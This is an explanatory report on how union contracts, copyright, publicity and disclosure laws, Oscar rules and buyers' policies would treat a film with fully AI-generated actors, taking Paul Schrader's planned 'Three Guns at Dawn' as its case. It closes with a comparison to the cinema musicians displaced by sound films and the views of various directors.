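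The damages could be serious for a small film. In the invented budget used earlier to explain pre-sales, three unknown actors cost $300,000 and three stars cost $3 million. If the fully generated version cost $1 million, an award based on the unknowns' pay would hurt the company, while one based on the stars' pay would ruin it. Nobody knows which figure an arbitrator would use, or how much more he might add. Crabtree-Ireland says this uncertainty is "itself a deterrent", and he is probably right about studios and banks. He also expects the process to take about a month, which is a problem for a producer who has already booked a crew.

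### The human voice exception

Under the 2026 definition, as under the old one, a character with a human voice is not a Synthetic. A company that had signed the contract could therefore generate the three brothers' faces and bodies and hire three people to speak the lines, apparently without having to notify the union about the AI actors. Hiring all three for five days at the $1,283 daily minimum, plus pension and health contributions, would cost about $23,400.

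That is very cheap protection against a claim for hundreds of thousands of dollars. In return, the union gets paid work for three people and some influence for them over the performances. But an actor who would have spent six weeks on set may now get a week in a recording booth. Schrader might not want to use the exception, because he hopes to go beyond hybrids.

Hiring an on-screen actor for one day and generating the rest of his scenes wouldn't save as much. The AI version of him would be a digital replica, and under the 2023 terms the producer generally has to pay him for the days he would have needed to perform those scenes in person. The 2026 contract extends the replica rules to copies a producer makes from ordinary footage without scanning the actor.

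The contract is less clear about crowds. In 2023 producers promised not to use digital copies of extras to avoid hiring the number of extras the contract covers for a scene, but a generated crowd doesn't copy anybody. The rule on synthetic performers refers to "performers", whom the contract mostly treats separately from background actors, so producers and the union could disagree about whether the rule covers a generated crowd. This gap is significant if American studios are most likely to use AI people first in crowds.

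The contract also has loose rules for short dramas made for phones, the format in which Chinese producers replaced actors fastest. If a studio starts making these dramas on more than an experimental basis, the union may ask for a meeting about terms. If the talks fail, the union may publish advice for actors negotiating on their own.

### Who has to follow the contract

A union contract binds only the companies that sign it. If a major studio or Netflix produced *Three Guns at Dawn*, the 2026 rules would apply in full. Netflix has signed the main film and television contract and also has its own agreement with the union. Fuster (2026) reported on November 17, in *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Tentative Deal With Netflix on Stand-Alone Contract*, that the two sides had agreed on a new version and that details would follow after the union's national board voted.

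Schrader is more likely to work with a small independent company. Independent producers often set up a new company for each film, and that company signs with SAG-AFTRA so it can hire union actors. The union forbids its members to work for companies that haven't signed. If Schrader generates every character, his company won't need union actors and will have no reason to sign. It could then make the film without telling the union anything.

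If Schrader generates only the brothers and casts union actors in the smaller parts, the company has to sign the union contract, then notify the union and bargain with it over the brothers. The contract therefore puts a bigger burden on the version of the film that employs more people. A producer undecided between the two versions might drop the human actors. Most probably won't, because a few recognizable supporting actors help sell a film, but the incentive is awkward for a union that wants to protect jobs.

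A foreign company is in much the same position as an American one that hasn't signed the union contract. The Chinese producers of *Sanxingdui: Future Past* had no duty to notify an American union, and neither would a French company that made Schrader's film. A studio that has signed could still argue that the rule doesn't cover a film it would have shot abroad with local actors, because the 2023 wording concerns performers who would have worked under the American contract. Unions abroad may have their own terms. An American distributor could buy the finished film without notifying the union, because that duty falls on the producer.

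### Schrader's own guilds

Schrader can avoid the actors' contract more easily than the writers' or directors' contracts. The Writers Guild and the Directors Guild of America require members to work only for companies that have signed with them. If he belongs to both, his company would probably have to sign both contracts even if the film had no human actors.

Neither guild's rules protect actors. Under the Writers Guild's contract since 2023, AI can't count as a writer and companies can't require writers to use it, though a writer may choose to if the company agrees. The main changes in 2026 concern regular meetings about AI and written notice when a company licenses scripts for AI training, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*. Schrader wrote *Three Guns at Dawn* himself, so these rules should not hinder him.

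An older Writers Guild rule might let Schrader buy the script back from Netflix. The writer of an original script can generally do so if the company that bought it hasn't made the film within five years. If Netflix bought the script in 2023, as Schrader said, he couldn't use that right before 2028. Without a deal before then, Netflix's ownership could stop the film more effectively than any rule about AI.

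The directors' contract mostly helps him. In its summary, the DGA (2026) reaffirmed that directors' work "must continue to be performed by a person." *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (DGA, 2026), written for television directors, states the principle that "footage is footage", whether it comes from a camera or a computer. Studios must also disclose their AI plans while negotiating to hire a director, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*. So a studio couldn't hire Schrader and then have technicians generate the brothers' performances without him.

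The Directors Guild could complicate Schrader's 2023 idea of directing with a Black co-director. It normally allows only one director per film but makes exceptions for established teams. Robert Rodriguez resigned from the guild in 2004 to share the directing credit on *Sin City* with Frank Miller.

### A face that looks like somebody's

American law protects actors against copies of themselves, but not against competition from invented people. The protection comes mainly from state right-of-publicity laws, which let people control the commercial use of their name, voice or likeness.

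A video model might give the corrupt cop a face very like a famous actor's. A California statute lets the actor sue anyone who knowingly uses his likeness in advertising or on products. An accidental resemblance isn't a knowing use, but it could become one if the actor's lawyer complains and the producer puts the face on the poster anyway. California judges have also developed a broader right that doesn't depend on intent, so a filmmaker who prompts for "the new Clint Eastwood" could be sued if the result looks too much like Eastwood. Eastwood himself brought one of the leading cases, *Eastwood v. Superior Court* (1983), over a National Enquirer cover story.

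Even a partial resemblance to a real person can expose an advertiser to a lawsuit. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the game-show hostess Vanna White sue Samsung over an advertisement that showed a robot in a wig and gown beside a board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*.

Films have more freedom than advertisements to depict real people because the First Amendment protects films as speech. In 2018 a California appeals court threw out Olivia de Havilland's case against the makers of *Feud*, a series in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her. But in 2011 California courts let the band No Doubt proceed with a case against Activision over a video game in which realistic digital versions of the band's members performed songs. A film in which an AI double of a famous actor performs looks closer to the No Doubt case. Whether an AI character can resemble a real actor by accident without breaking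 the law is a harder question, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

Since January 2025, California has required producers to get permission from a dead performer's heirs before using a digital replica of the performer in a film, with exceptions for uses such as documentary and satire. The NO FAKES Act would create a national right against unauthorised replicas. Union members were still asking Congress in June to pass it (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*), and it does not appear to have become law since. Even if it passes, it wouldn't affect three brothers who don't resemble anyone in particular, because it covers only recognisable people.

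Schrader can manage this risk fairly easily by running each brother's face through an image search before generating the film and changing any that look too much like a real person.

### What the producer would own

Copyright is a bigger problem, because under American law only a human can be the author of a copyrighted work. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture, so the case didn't settle how much a person has to contribute to count as an author.

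The US Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the result to make them its authors, even if they revise the prompts many times. Courts don't have to agree with the office. The artist Jason Allen, who says he used more than 600 prompts to make one picture, sued in 2024 after the office refused to register it.

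If Schrader generated every frame, his company could probably still own:

- The script, including the dialogue and the brothers as he wrote them.
- The editing, because a person chose the clips and put them in order.
- Any music, voices or effects work by people.
- Whatever remains visible of human work that he fed into the model, such as a drawing of the cop or a video of himself playing the part.

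Nobody would probably own the copyright in a clip taken straight from the model. The company could probably still act against someone who copied the whole film, because that would also copy the script and the editing. But it would struggle to stop a rival from reusing a generated shot of Los Angeles at night or putting the cop's face in a different crime film.

That is a problem for anyone who wants to own an AI star. The owner could try trademark law, or have an artist draw the face first and use the drawing as a reference. The last option on the list also gives Schrader a legal reason to perform the parts himself.

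The company also has to tell the Copyright Office which substantial parts of the film were AI-generated, and it can't claim copyright in those parts. Distributors usually want proof that a seller owns what it is selling, so gaps in ownership could lower the film's price or at least raise legal costs. Copyright may be easier to get in other countries. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture because the user had made enough choices in prompting and refining it.

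### Telling the audience

New York's law on AI actors applies only to advertising. Since June 9, 2026, anyone who produces an advertisement that they know includes a synthetic performer has had to disclose this conspicuously. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law exempts advertisements for films if the AI actor appears in them much as in the film, so an ordinary trailer for *Three Guns at Dawn* would not need a label. A whisky advertisement featuring one of the film's brothers would need one.

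The European Union's AI Act has transparency rules that cover films themselves. They have applied since August 2, 2026, though the makers of existing AI models have some extra time to add machine-readable marks to their output. A filmmaker who uses AI professionally has to disclose a "deep fake", which the act defines as realistic AI content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and could pass as authentic. The brothers may not resemble any existing person, but a generated street in South Central might well resemble an existing place. The act can apply to an American filmmaker if people in the EU see the result.

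For obviously artistic or fictional work, the filmmaker only has to disclose the AI content in a way that doesn't spoil the viewer's enjoyment. A line in the credits would probably be enough. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (whichever is lower, for a small company), but complying costs almost nothing.

An AI label could put some viewers off, but Schrader has already publicised his plan. Disclosure rules are a greater burden on a director who wants to use one AI actor in a conventional film without mentioning it.

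### The Oscars

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences comes closest to an outright ban, but only for some of its prizes. Its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) limits acting awards to roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent." Screenplays must be human-authored, and the Academy may ask filmmakers how they used AI. TheWrap's *Oscars Rule Changes Ban AI Actors and Overhaul International Submission Process* calls these rules the Academy's strongest dismissal of AI contributions so far. The Academy told NPR that its rules had always evolved with technology such as sound, colour and computer effects, according to Michigan Public's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026).

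The Academy is less strict about other uses of AI. PetaPixel's *The Oscar Must Go to a Human for Performances and Writing* (2026) quotes its position that AI tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of a nomination. Voters are supposed to consider how central a human was to the creative work.

The ban would therefore still allow a film with no human actors to compete for best picture, directing or original screenplay. Schrader's only Oscar nomination so far was for the original screenplay of *First Reformed*. He would still have to persuade the Academy's voters, and actors are its largest branch.

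To qualify for best picture, a film must also meet two of four inclusion standards, one of which concerns the people and stories on screen. If Schrader generated the brothers as Black men, they presumably wouldn't count as Black actors, though a story centred on Black characters might satisfy the standard anyway. The other three concern the crew, training opportunities and marketing staff, and a very small company might struggle to meet some of them without a larger distributor.

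These rules apply to films released in 2026. If *Three Guns at Dawn* comes out, it will be after 2026, and the Academy reviews its rules every year.

### Festivals and buyers

Festival programmers can reject any film, so they don't need a formal ban to keep out films with AI actors. They can also accept one, as Tribeca did with *Dreams of Violets* in June 2026 despite objections. Schrader has a better chance than most directors of getting a similar film accepted because festivals have shown his work for decades.

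Netflix's 2025 guidance requires its production partners to get written approval before using generative AI to create main characters or other elements central to the story. They also shouldn't use it to replace performances or union work without consent. This would cover the three brothers if Netflix commissioned the film. It is less clear how Netflix would treat a finished film offered for sale, because the guidance is for productions it commissions. Other buyers can set similar conditions in private contracts or refuse the film.

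### How each rule treats a film with no human actors

| Rule | Effect | What it means for Schrader |
|---|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA contract, if the producer has signed | Conditions | Notice, bargaining and "significant additional value", unless humans provide the voices |
| SAG-AFTRA contract, if the producer has not signed or is foreign | Ignores | No duty to the union |
| Writers' and directors' contracts | Ignores | They govern his own work, not the casting |
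| Right of publicity | Ignores | It matters only if a face or voice resembles a real person's |
| US copyright | Conditions | The company owns only the human contributions |
| New York advertising law | Ignores | Ordinary film advertising is exempt |
| EU AI Act | Conditions | Probably a line in the credits |
| Oscars for acting | Forbids | No AI actor can win |
| Other Oscars | Conditions | A human must write the script, and the Academy may ask about AI |
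| Netflix guidance | Conditions | Written approval if Netflix commissions the film |

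## "You can't stop it": whether AI actors are inevitable

Schrader told The Hollywood Reporter that nobody can stop AI, and he repeated it after the backlash to his film, according to Giacomazzo. The A.V. Club put the remark down to his "life-long Calvinist determinism". He has not set out his reasoning in full, but plenty of people in film and technology make the same argument. It usually goes something like this:

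1. Tools good enough to make AI actors will be available to anyone.
2. Some producers will use them, because they cost less than human actors.
3. No union, government or awards body can prevent all of those producers from doing so.
4. Resisting AI actors is therefore futile.

The premises are mostly true. Anyone with a credit card can already rent a good video model, and people can download others, such as LTX-2.3, and run them on their own computers. A company can change the rules of an online service, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied. The doubtful premise is that the models are good enough. They can produce a passable character for a phone drama but still struggle with the lead in a feature. They have improved so quickly, though, that it would be rash to assume this limit will last long.

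The second premise requires only a few willing producers, and China alone has many. Saving money is a weaker reason to use AI actors than it looks, because producers also care about what a film earns. *Sanxingdui: Future Past* saved on actors but opened to nearly empty cinemas. The third premise is also true, since SAG-AFTRA can't bind a company that hasn't signed its contract and the Academy can only withhold a prize.

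But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the same argument could be made about non-union films. For decades, cameras have been available to anyone, non-union actors have been cheaper, and nobody has been able to prevent producers from hiring them. People make a lot of non-union films, but SAG-AFTRA still sets the minimum pay on nearly every big American film because the producers want actors who belong to it.

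Whether Schrader is right depends on what he means by "stop":

- Preventing every use of AI actors is impossible, so on this meaning he is right.
- Keeping AI actors marginal may be possible in some kinds of film. It has already failed in Chinese short dramas, but AI actors are still rare in American features.
- Setting the terms on which producers use them is possible, because the union has had a contract that does this since 2023.

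His best response concerns the last of these. If producers who ignore the terms make cheaper films and take the audience, the terms will cover less and less of the business. Something similar happened to musicians a century ago.

### The cinema musicians

Silent films were usually shown with live music. A small-town cinema might have a pianist, while the Roxy in New York, which opened in March 1927, had an orchestra of about 110. American cinemas employed about 22,000 musicians in the mid-1920s.

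Warner Bros. began to replace cinema musicians with recordings before its films had spoken dialogue. Its Vitaphone system played a disc in time with the picture. The first feature to use it, *Don Juan* (1926), had a score recorded by the New York Philharmonic. A cinema that bought the equipment could offer a famous orchestra every night and dismiss its own musicians. *The Jazz Singer* added songs and a little talking in October 1927 and was a huge hit. Within a few years, most American cinemas had converted to sound.

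The American Federation of Musicians says 22,000 jobs were lost within three years. By other estimates, about 4,000 musicians were still playing in theatres in the mid-1930s, which would mean that more than four in five of the jobs had gone. Some of the musicians would have lost their jobs in the Depression anyway. Hollywood hired only a few hundred musicians to record soundtracks. The union put the number at 300 in its advertisements, or one for every 73 who had played in cinemas.

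Joseph Weber, the union's president, expected the public to tire of recorded music. In 1930 the union set up the Music Defense League, which ran newspaper ads showing a sinister robot playing or destroying instruments. Each ad included a coupon for readers to send in to support live music. The campaign reportedly cost more than $500,000. Many people returned the coupon but kept going to the talkies.

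The union did better once it had something to withhold. In August 1942 Weber's successor, James Petrillo, stopped its members from making new records, though they could still play live. The record companies sold the recordings they had stockpiled, then recorded singers backed by other singers, who didn't belong to his union. Decca gave in after 13 months, and Columbia and RCA Victor held out until November 1944. They agreed to pay the union a small royalty on each record, which it used to pay musicians to play free concerts. A 1947 law ended funds run by unions alone, so after a second strike the companies paid into a fund with an independent trustee. That fund still exists. In the 1940s the union also got the big film studios to keep full-time orchestras of a guaranteed size, which they did until 1958.

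So the musicians failed to keep recorded sound marginal but eventually set some of the terms for its use. This took about 15 years, far too long to help most of those who had lost their jobs. It also caused a fight over who should get the money. Hollywood musicians resented that payments for the reuse of their work went into the fund, and in 1958 they voted for a rival union to represent them at the studios.

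Like the cinema musicians, extras draw few people to the cinema, so producers can replace them without losing many customers. The comparison works less well for leading actors, because audiences do go to see them. Sound also let audiences hear the stars speak and sing, which they wanted. AI actors save producers money, but so far they have mostly given audiences a worse version of what they already had.

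Another difference is bargaining power. Petrillo won because the record companies needed living musicians to make new records. A film made entirely with AI actors may not need any performers, and a strike can't undo what a model has already learned from existing footage. SAG-AFTRA's power comes from the films that still need human actors. For now that is nearly everything the big studios make, but the union will lose some of that power as AI becomes able to fill more kinds of roles. The union did act sooner than the musicians, winning its first terms on AI actors before American studios were using any. Its current contract expires in mid-2030, and the effectiveness of a strike then will depend on how much the studios still need actors.

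### Altering people and replacing them

Most of the famous directors who defend AI use it to alter footage of human actors or to add things around them, but Schrader wants to use it to replace the actors.

Danny Boyle, who directed *Slumdog Millionaire*, used about 30 seconds of generative AI in *Ink*, a film about Rupert Murdoch's *Sun* newspaper, and disclosed it in the credits. According to GamesRadar+'s *28 Days Later director Danny Boyle admits using "about 30 seconds" of AI*, he used it to make some old photographs move and to add mice to the newsroom. He has avoided using real animals since the animal rights group PETA complained about the chimps in *28 Days Later*. Boyle called AI a useful tool, "provided you pay actors if you're going to replace them".

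At the Toronto festival about a week later, Boyle told an audience he had made sure that the AI in *Ink* put no actors out of work, and that he would always employ actors. Some people jeered. According to The Canadian Press' *Director Danny Boyle defends use of AI in new film 'Ink'* (2026), one of them shouted that he should never use AI in a film again, and the moderator ended the questions. *Danny Boyle 'very responsible' about use of AI* reports that he would never use it in place of an actor. This is stricter than his first rule, which allowed replacement if the actors were paid, similar to the "Tilly Tax" that the studios refused to consider. Neither rule protects visual effects artists, and GamesRadar+ asks why he couldn't have hired some of them to make the mice.

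David Fincher, the director of *Se7en* and *The Social Network*, used far more AI in *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*, a Netflix film with Brad Pitt. After early screenings in November, viewers complained about fake-looking signs and traffic and about faces that changed during a scene. In *David Fincher’s New Movie Is Apparently Stuffed With AI*, Landymore (2026) reports that the filmmaker Patrick Tomasso thought he had also seen "full body performance swaps". Fincher gradually revealed how he had used AI. In *David Fincher and the Cliff Booth AI Snafu*, Lopez (2026) lists rerecording dialogue, fixing wigs and eyelines, and inserting actors into scenes.

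Fincher's main reason is control. In The A.V. Club's *David Fincher says AI is great for fixing all the imperfect humans* (2026), he says he would like to hire the same people as now, film the main version of a scene 20 or 25 times on a real set, and use AI to correct the focus or a hair across an actor's eye. The movement would still come from real people, but they "will only have to do it 15 times." He also dislikes how many people a film set needs. In The A.V. Club's *David Fincher "could see" Cliff Booth being his last movie* (2026), he says he isn't against paying people to work, but that throwing manpower at a problem is no longer the solution.

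Fincher also told the Los Angeles Times, "Well, it exists. Should we not use it?" This is close to Schrader's argument and just as incomplete, because a director can decline to use something that exists. Fincher himself told The Telegraph that he would never let a laptop decide where the camera goes or what happens in front of it, according to *David Fincher Considers Ending Career After Setting His Reputation on Fire* (Landymore, 2026). He is keeping AI out of the part of filmmaking he cares about most, and many actors want to keep it out of acting for the same reason.

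If Fincher only corrects where Pitt is looking, Pitt is still giving the performance and is not an AI actor. He isn't one either if AI puts him into a scene he never played. That result is closer to a digital replica, and the contract has rules on consent and pay for replicas.

Whether AI alters people or replaces them doesn't determine who loses work, though. If Fincher needs 15 takes of a scene that used to take 60, the crew and the extras may get fewer days of work, even though everyone on screen is human. An AI actor in a film like *Dreams of Violets*, by contrast, may not displace anyone.

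Tools for altering footage could also help human actors compete. AI actors appeal to directors partly because a scene can be changed without calling anybody back. If directors can do the same with footage of human actors, they have less reason to do without them. Netflix has invested in this approach, paying $587 million for InterPositive, Ben Affleck's AI company, which makes post-production tools, according to Lopez. Affleck said in 2024 that AI lacked the taste to put several actors in a room and build a scene with them, but that he wouldn't like to be in the visual effects business (Berger, 2024, *Ben Affleck says AI can’t ‘replace human beings making films’*).

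Steven Soderbergh offers a more general defence in ArtReview's *The Interview*. He says he doesn't see much difference between what the models do and what he does, presumably because he also learned from other people's films. That is a decent reply to objections to how companies train the models, but actors could accept it and still object to losing roles.

### Directors who say no

James Cameron makes the clearest case against AI actors. He joined the board of the company Stability AI in 2024 and wants AI to make visual effects cheaper, but in November 2025 he told CBS that the idea of making up an actor and a performance from a text prompt was "horrifying to me". Human actors play the blue aliens in his *Avatar* films through performance capture. He thinks a model can only give a director an average of what people have already done, without the quirks of a particular actor.

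Guillermo del Toro rejects all generative AI, and therefore AI actors. When NPR asked about it in October 2025, he said, "I'd rather die." He had just made *Frankenstein*, and he compared the people building AI to Victor Frankenstein, who creates something without considering the consequences.

Rian Johnson, who made the *Knives Out* films, also condemned generative AI, in The Playlist's *Rian Johnson On His Next Sci-Fi Thriller, Rejecting AI, His Netflix Deal* (2026). Richard Linklater, the director of *Boyhood*, predicted that "AI is not going to make a film" in AFP's *AI cannot make cinema, director Linklater says* (2025), arguing that storytelling has to connect to humanity. AI features have since reached cinemas, but people conceived and directed them, so his prediction may still be right.

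Far Out's *Why are older directors so excited about AI?* suggests that directors such as Schrader and Scorsese like AI partly because they have nothing left to prove and won't have to live with the consequences. This fits Schrader, who has said he personally doesn't have much to fear. But Cameron is 72, Linklater is 66 and del Toro is 62, so age can't be the whole explanation.

### Organised resistance

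The people organising against AI actors mostly want to limit AI or set terms for it. The Creators Coalition on AI, which the director Daniel Kwan and the actors Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Natasha Lyonne helped launch in December 2025, said at the start that it was not rejecting AI completely and that "The technology is here." It asks for protection for jobs, limits on deepfakes, and consent and payment when companies use people's work.

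The unions sometimes sound stricter than they are. During the row over Tilly Norwood, SAG-AFTRA said it was "opposed to the replacement of human performers by synthetics," as ArcaMax reported, but the following year it signed a contract that allows such replacement under certain conditions. IATSE, the union for film crews, accepts AI as a tool so long as members don't lose their jobs, according to Duke University. Fincher's plan for smaller crews would be hard to reconcile with that condition.

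Strikes have achieved the most so far. Film and television actors stopped work for 118 days in 2023 and won their first AI terms. Video game performers then struck for almost a year, until mid-2025, largely over AI. Their contract requires consent for digital replicas and lets performers suspend that consent during a strike, so a company can't use replicas of striking performers to continue work on a game. This protection doesn't work against AI actors, because they aren't copies of anyone.

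In December 2025 the British actors' union Equity asked members working in film and television whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to get better AI protections, and 99% of those who voted said yes. The vote was only indicative, but it showed producers that a refusal was possible. Refusing scans would make replicas of actors harder to produce, but it would have little effect on a company that invents its characters.

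Public complaints have had more mixed results. In June 2024, the Prince Charles Cinema in London cancelled the premiere of *The Last Screenwriter*, the film scripted by ChatGPT, after about 200 people complained. The makers released it online for free. Amazon also backed down over its AI anime dubs after complaints. Complaints can keep AI work out of a particular cinema or company, but its makers can release it elsewhere.

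They may also teach filmmakers to keep quiet about using AI. Boyle's credits disclosed 30 seconds of AI, and people jeered at him for it. Other directors could reasonably decide it is safer to say nothing. Audiences then wouldn't know what to avoid, which would make AI harder to keep marginal.

None of these campaigns protected actors in Chinese short dramas. China doesn't allow independent unions, so the actors had no equivalent of SAG-AFTRA to bargain for them when producers switched to AI. A union might have slowed the switch or won some compensation, but it would have had trouble enforcing a contract because the dramas were so cheap and quick to make.

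### "Find another way"

Schrader could accept most of this and still think the campaigners are giving young people false hope. He doesn't claim the change is good, and he warned younger filmmakers at AI on the Lot, "You're going to have to find another way." He said that if he ran a film school, he would start by hiring "a bunch of techies", because showing old movies wouldn't keep the students, according to *Filmmaker Paul Schrader lets loose in zesty keynote at AI conference*.

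The history of the musicians strongly supports his warning. The studio orchestras of the 1940s gave a few hundred musicians good terms, but by then roughly 18,000 cinema musicians had lost their jobs. A violinist who found another trade in 1928 probably did better than one who waited for the public to get tired of talkies. If cheap films with AI actors become good enough to take the audience, actors could also win excellent terms for a shrinking number of jobs. A 20-year-old deciding whether to train as an actor would then be better off with Schrader's warning than with reassurance from a union.

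That is a serious argument, but it depends on audiences accepting AI actors in much more than short dramas. Schrader's forecast could also help make itself come true. Students hear it, but investors and studio executives do too, and if enough investors and executives believe that acting jobs are gone, they will stop looking for ways to keep those jobs.

He also has more influence than his argument implies. If an unknown director decided against making an AI crime film, somebody else would make a similar one. But a film by the writer of *Taxi Driver* could make AI actors respectable to festivals and financiers who would ignore most other AI films. So even if he can't stop AI, his choice could affect how quickly AI actors spread.

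Schrader hasn't explained what the other way is. His remark about film schools suggests that young directors should learn the tools, which is probably good advice whatever happens to actors. It is less useful to the actors. Some of them could perform in reference videos for generated characters, but one person can play several parts, so there would be fewer jobs.
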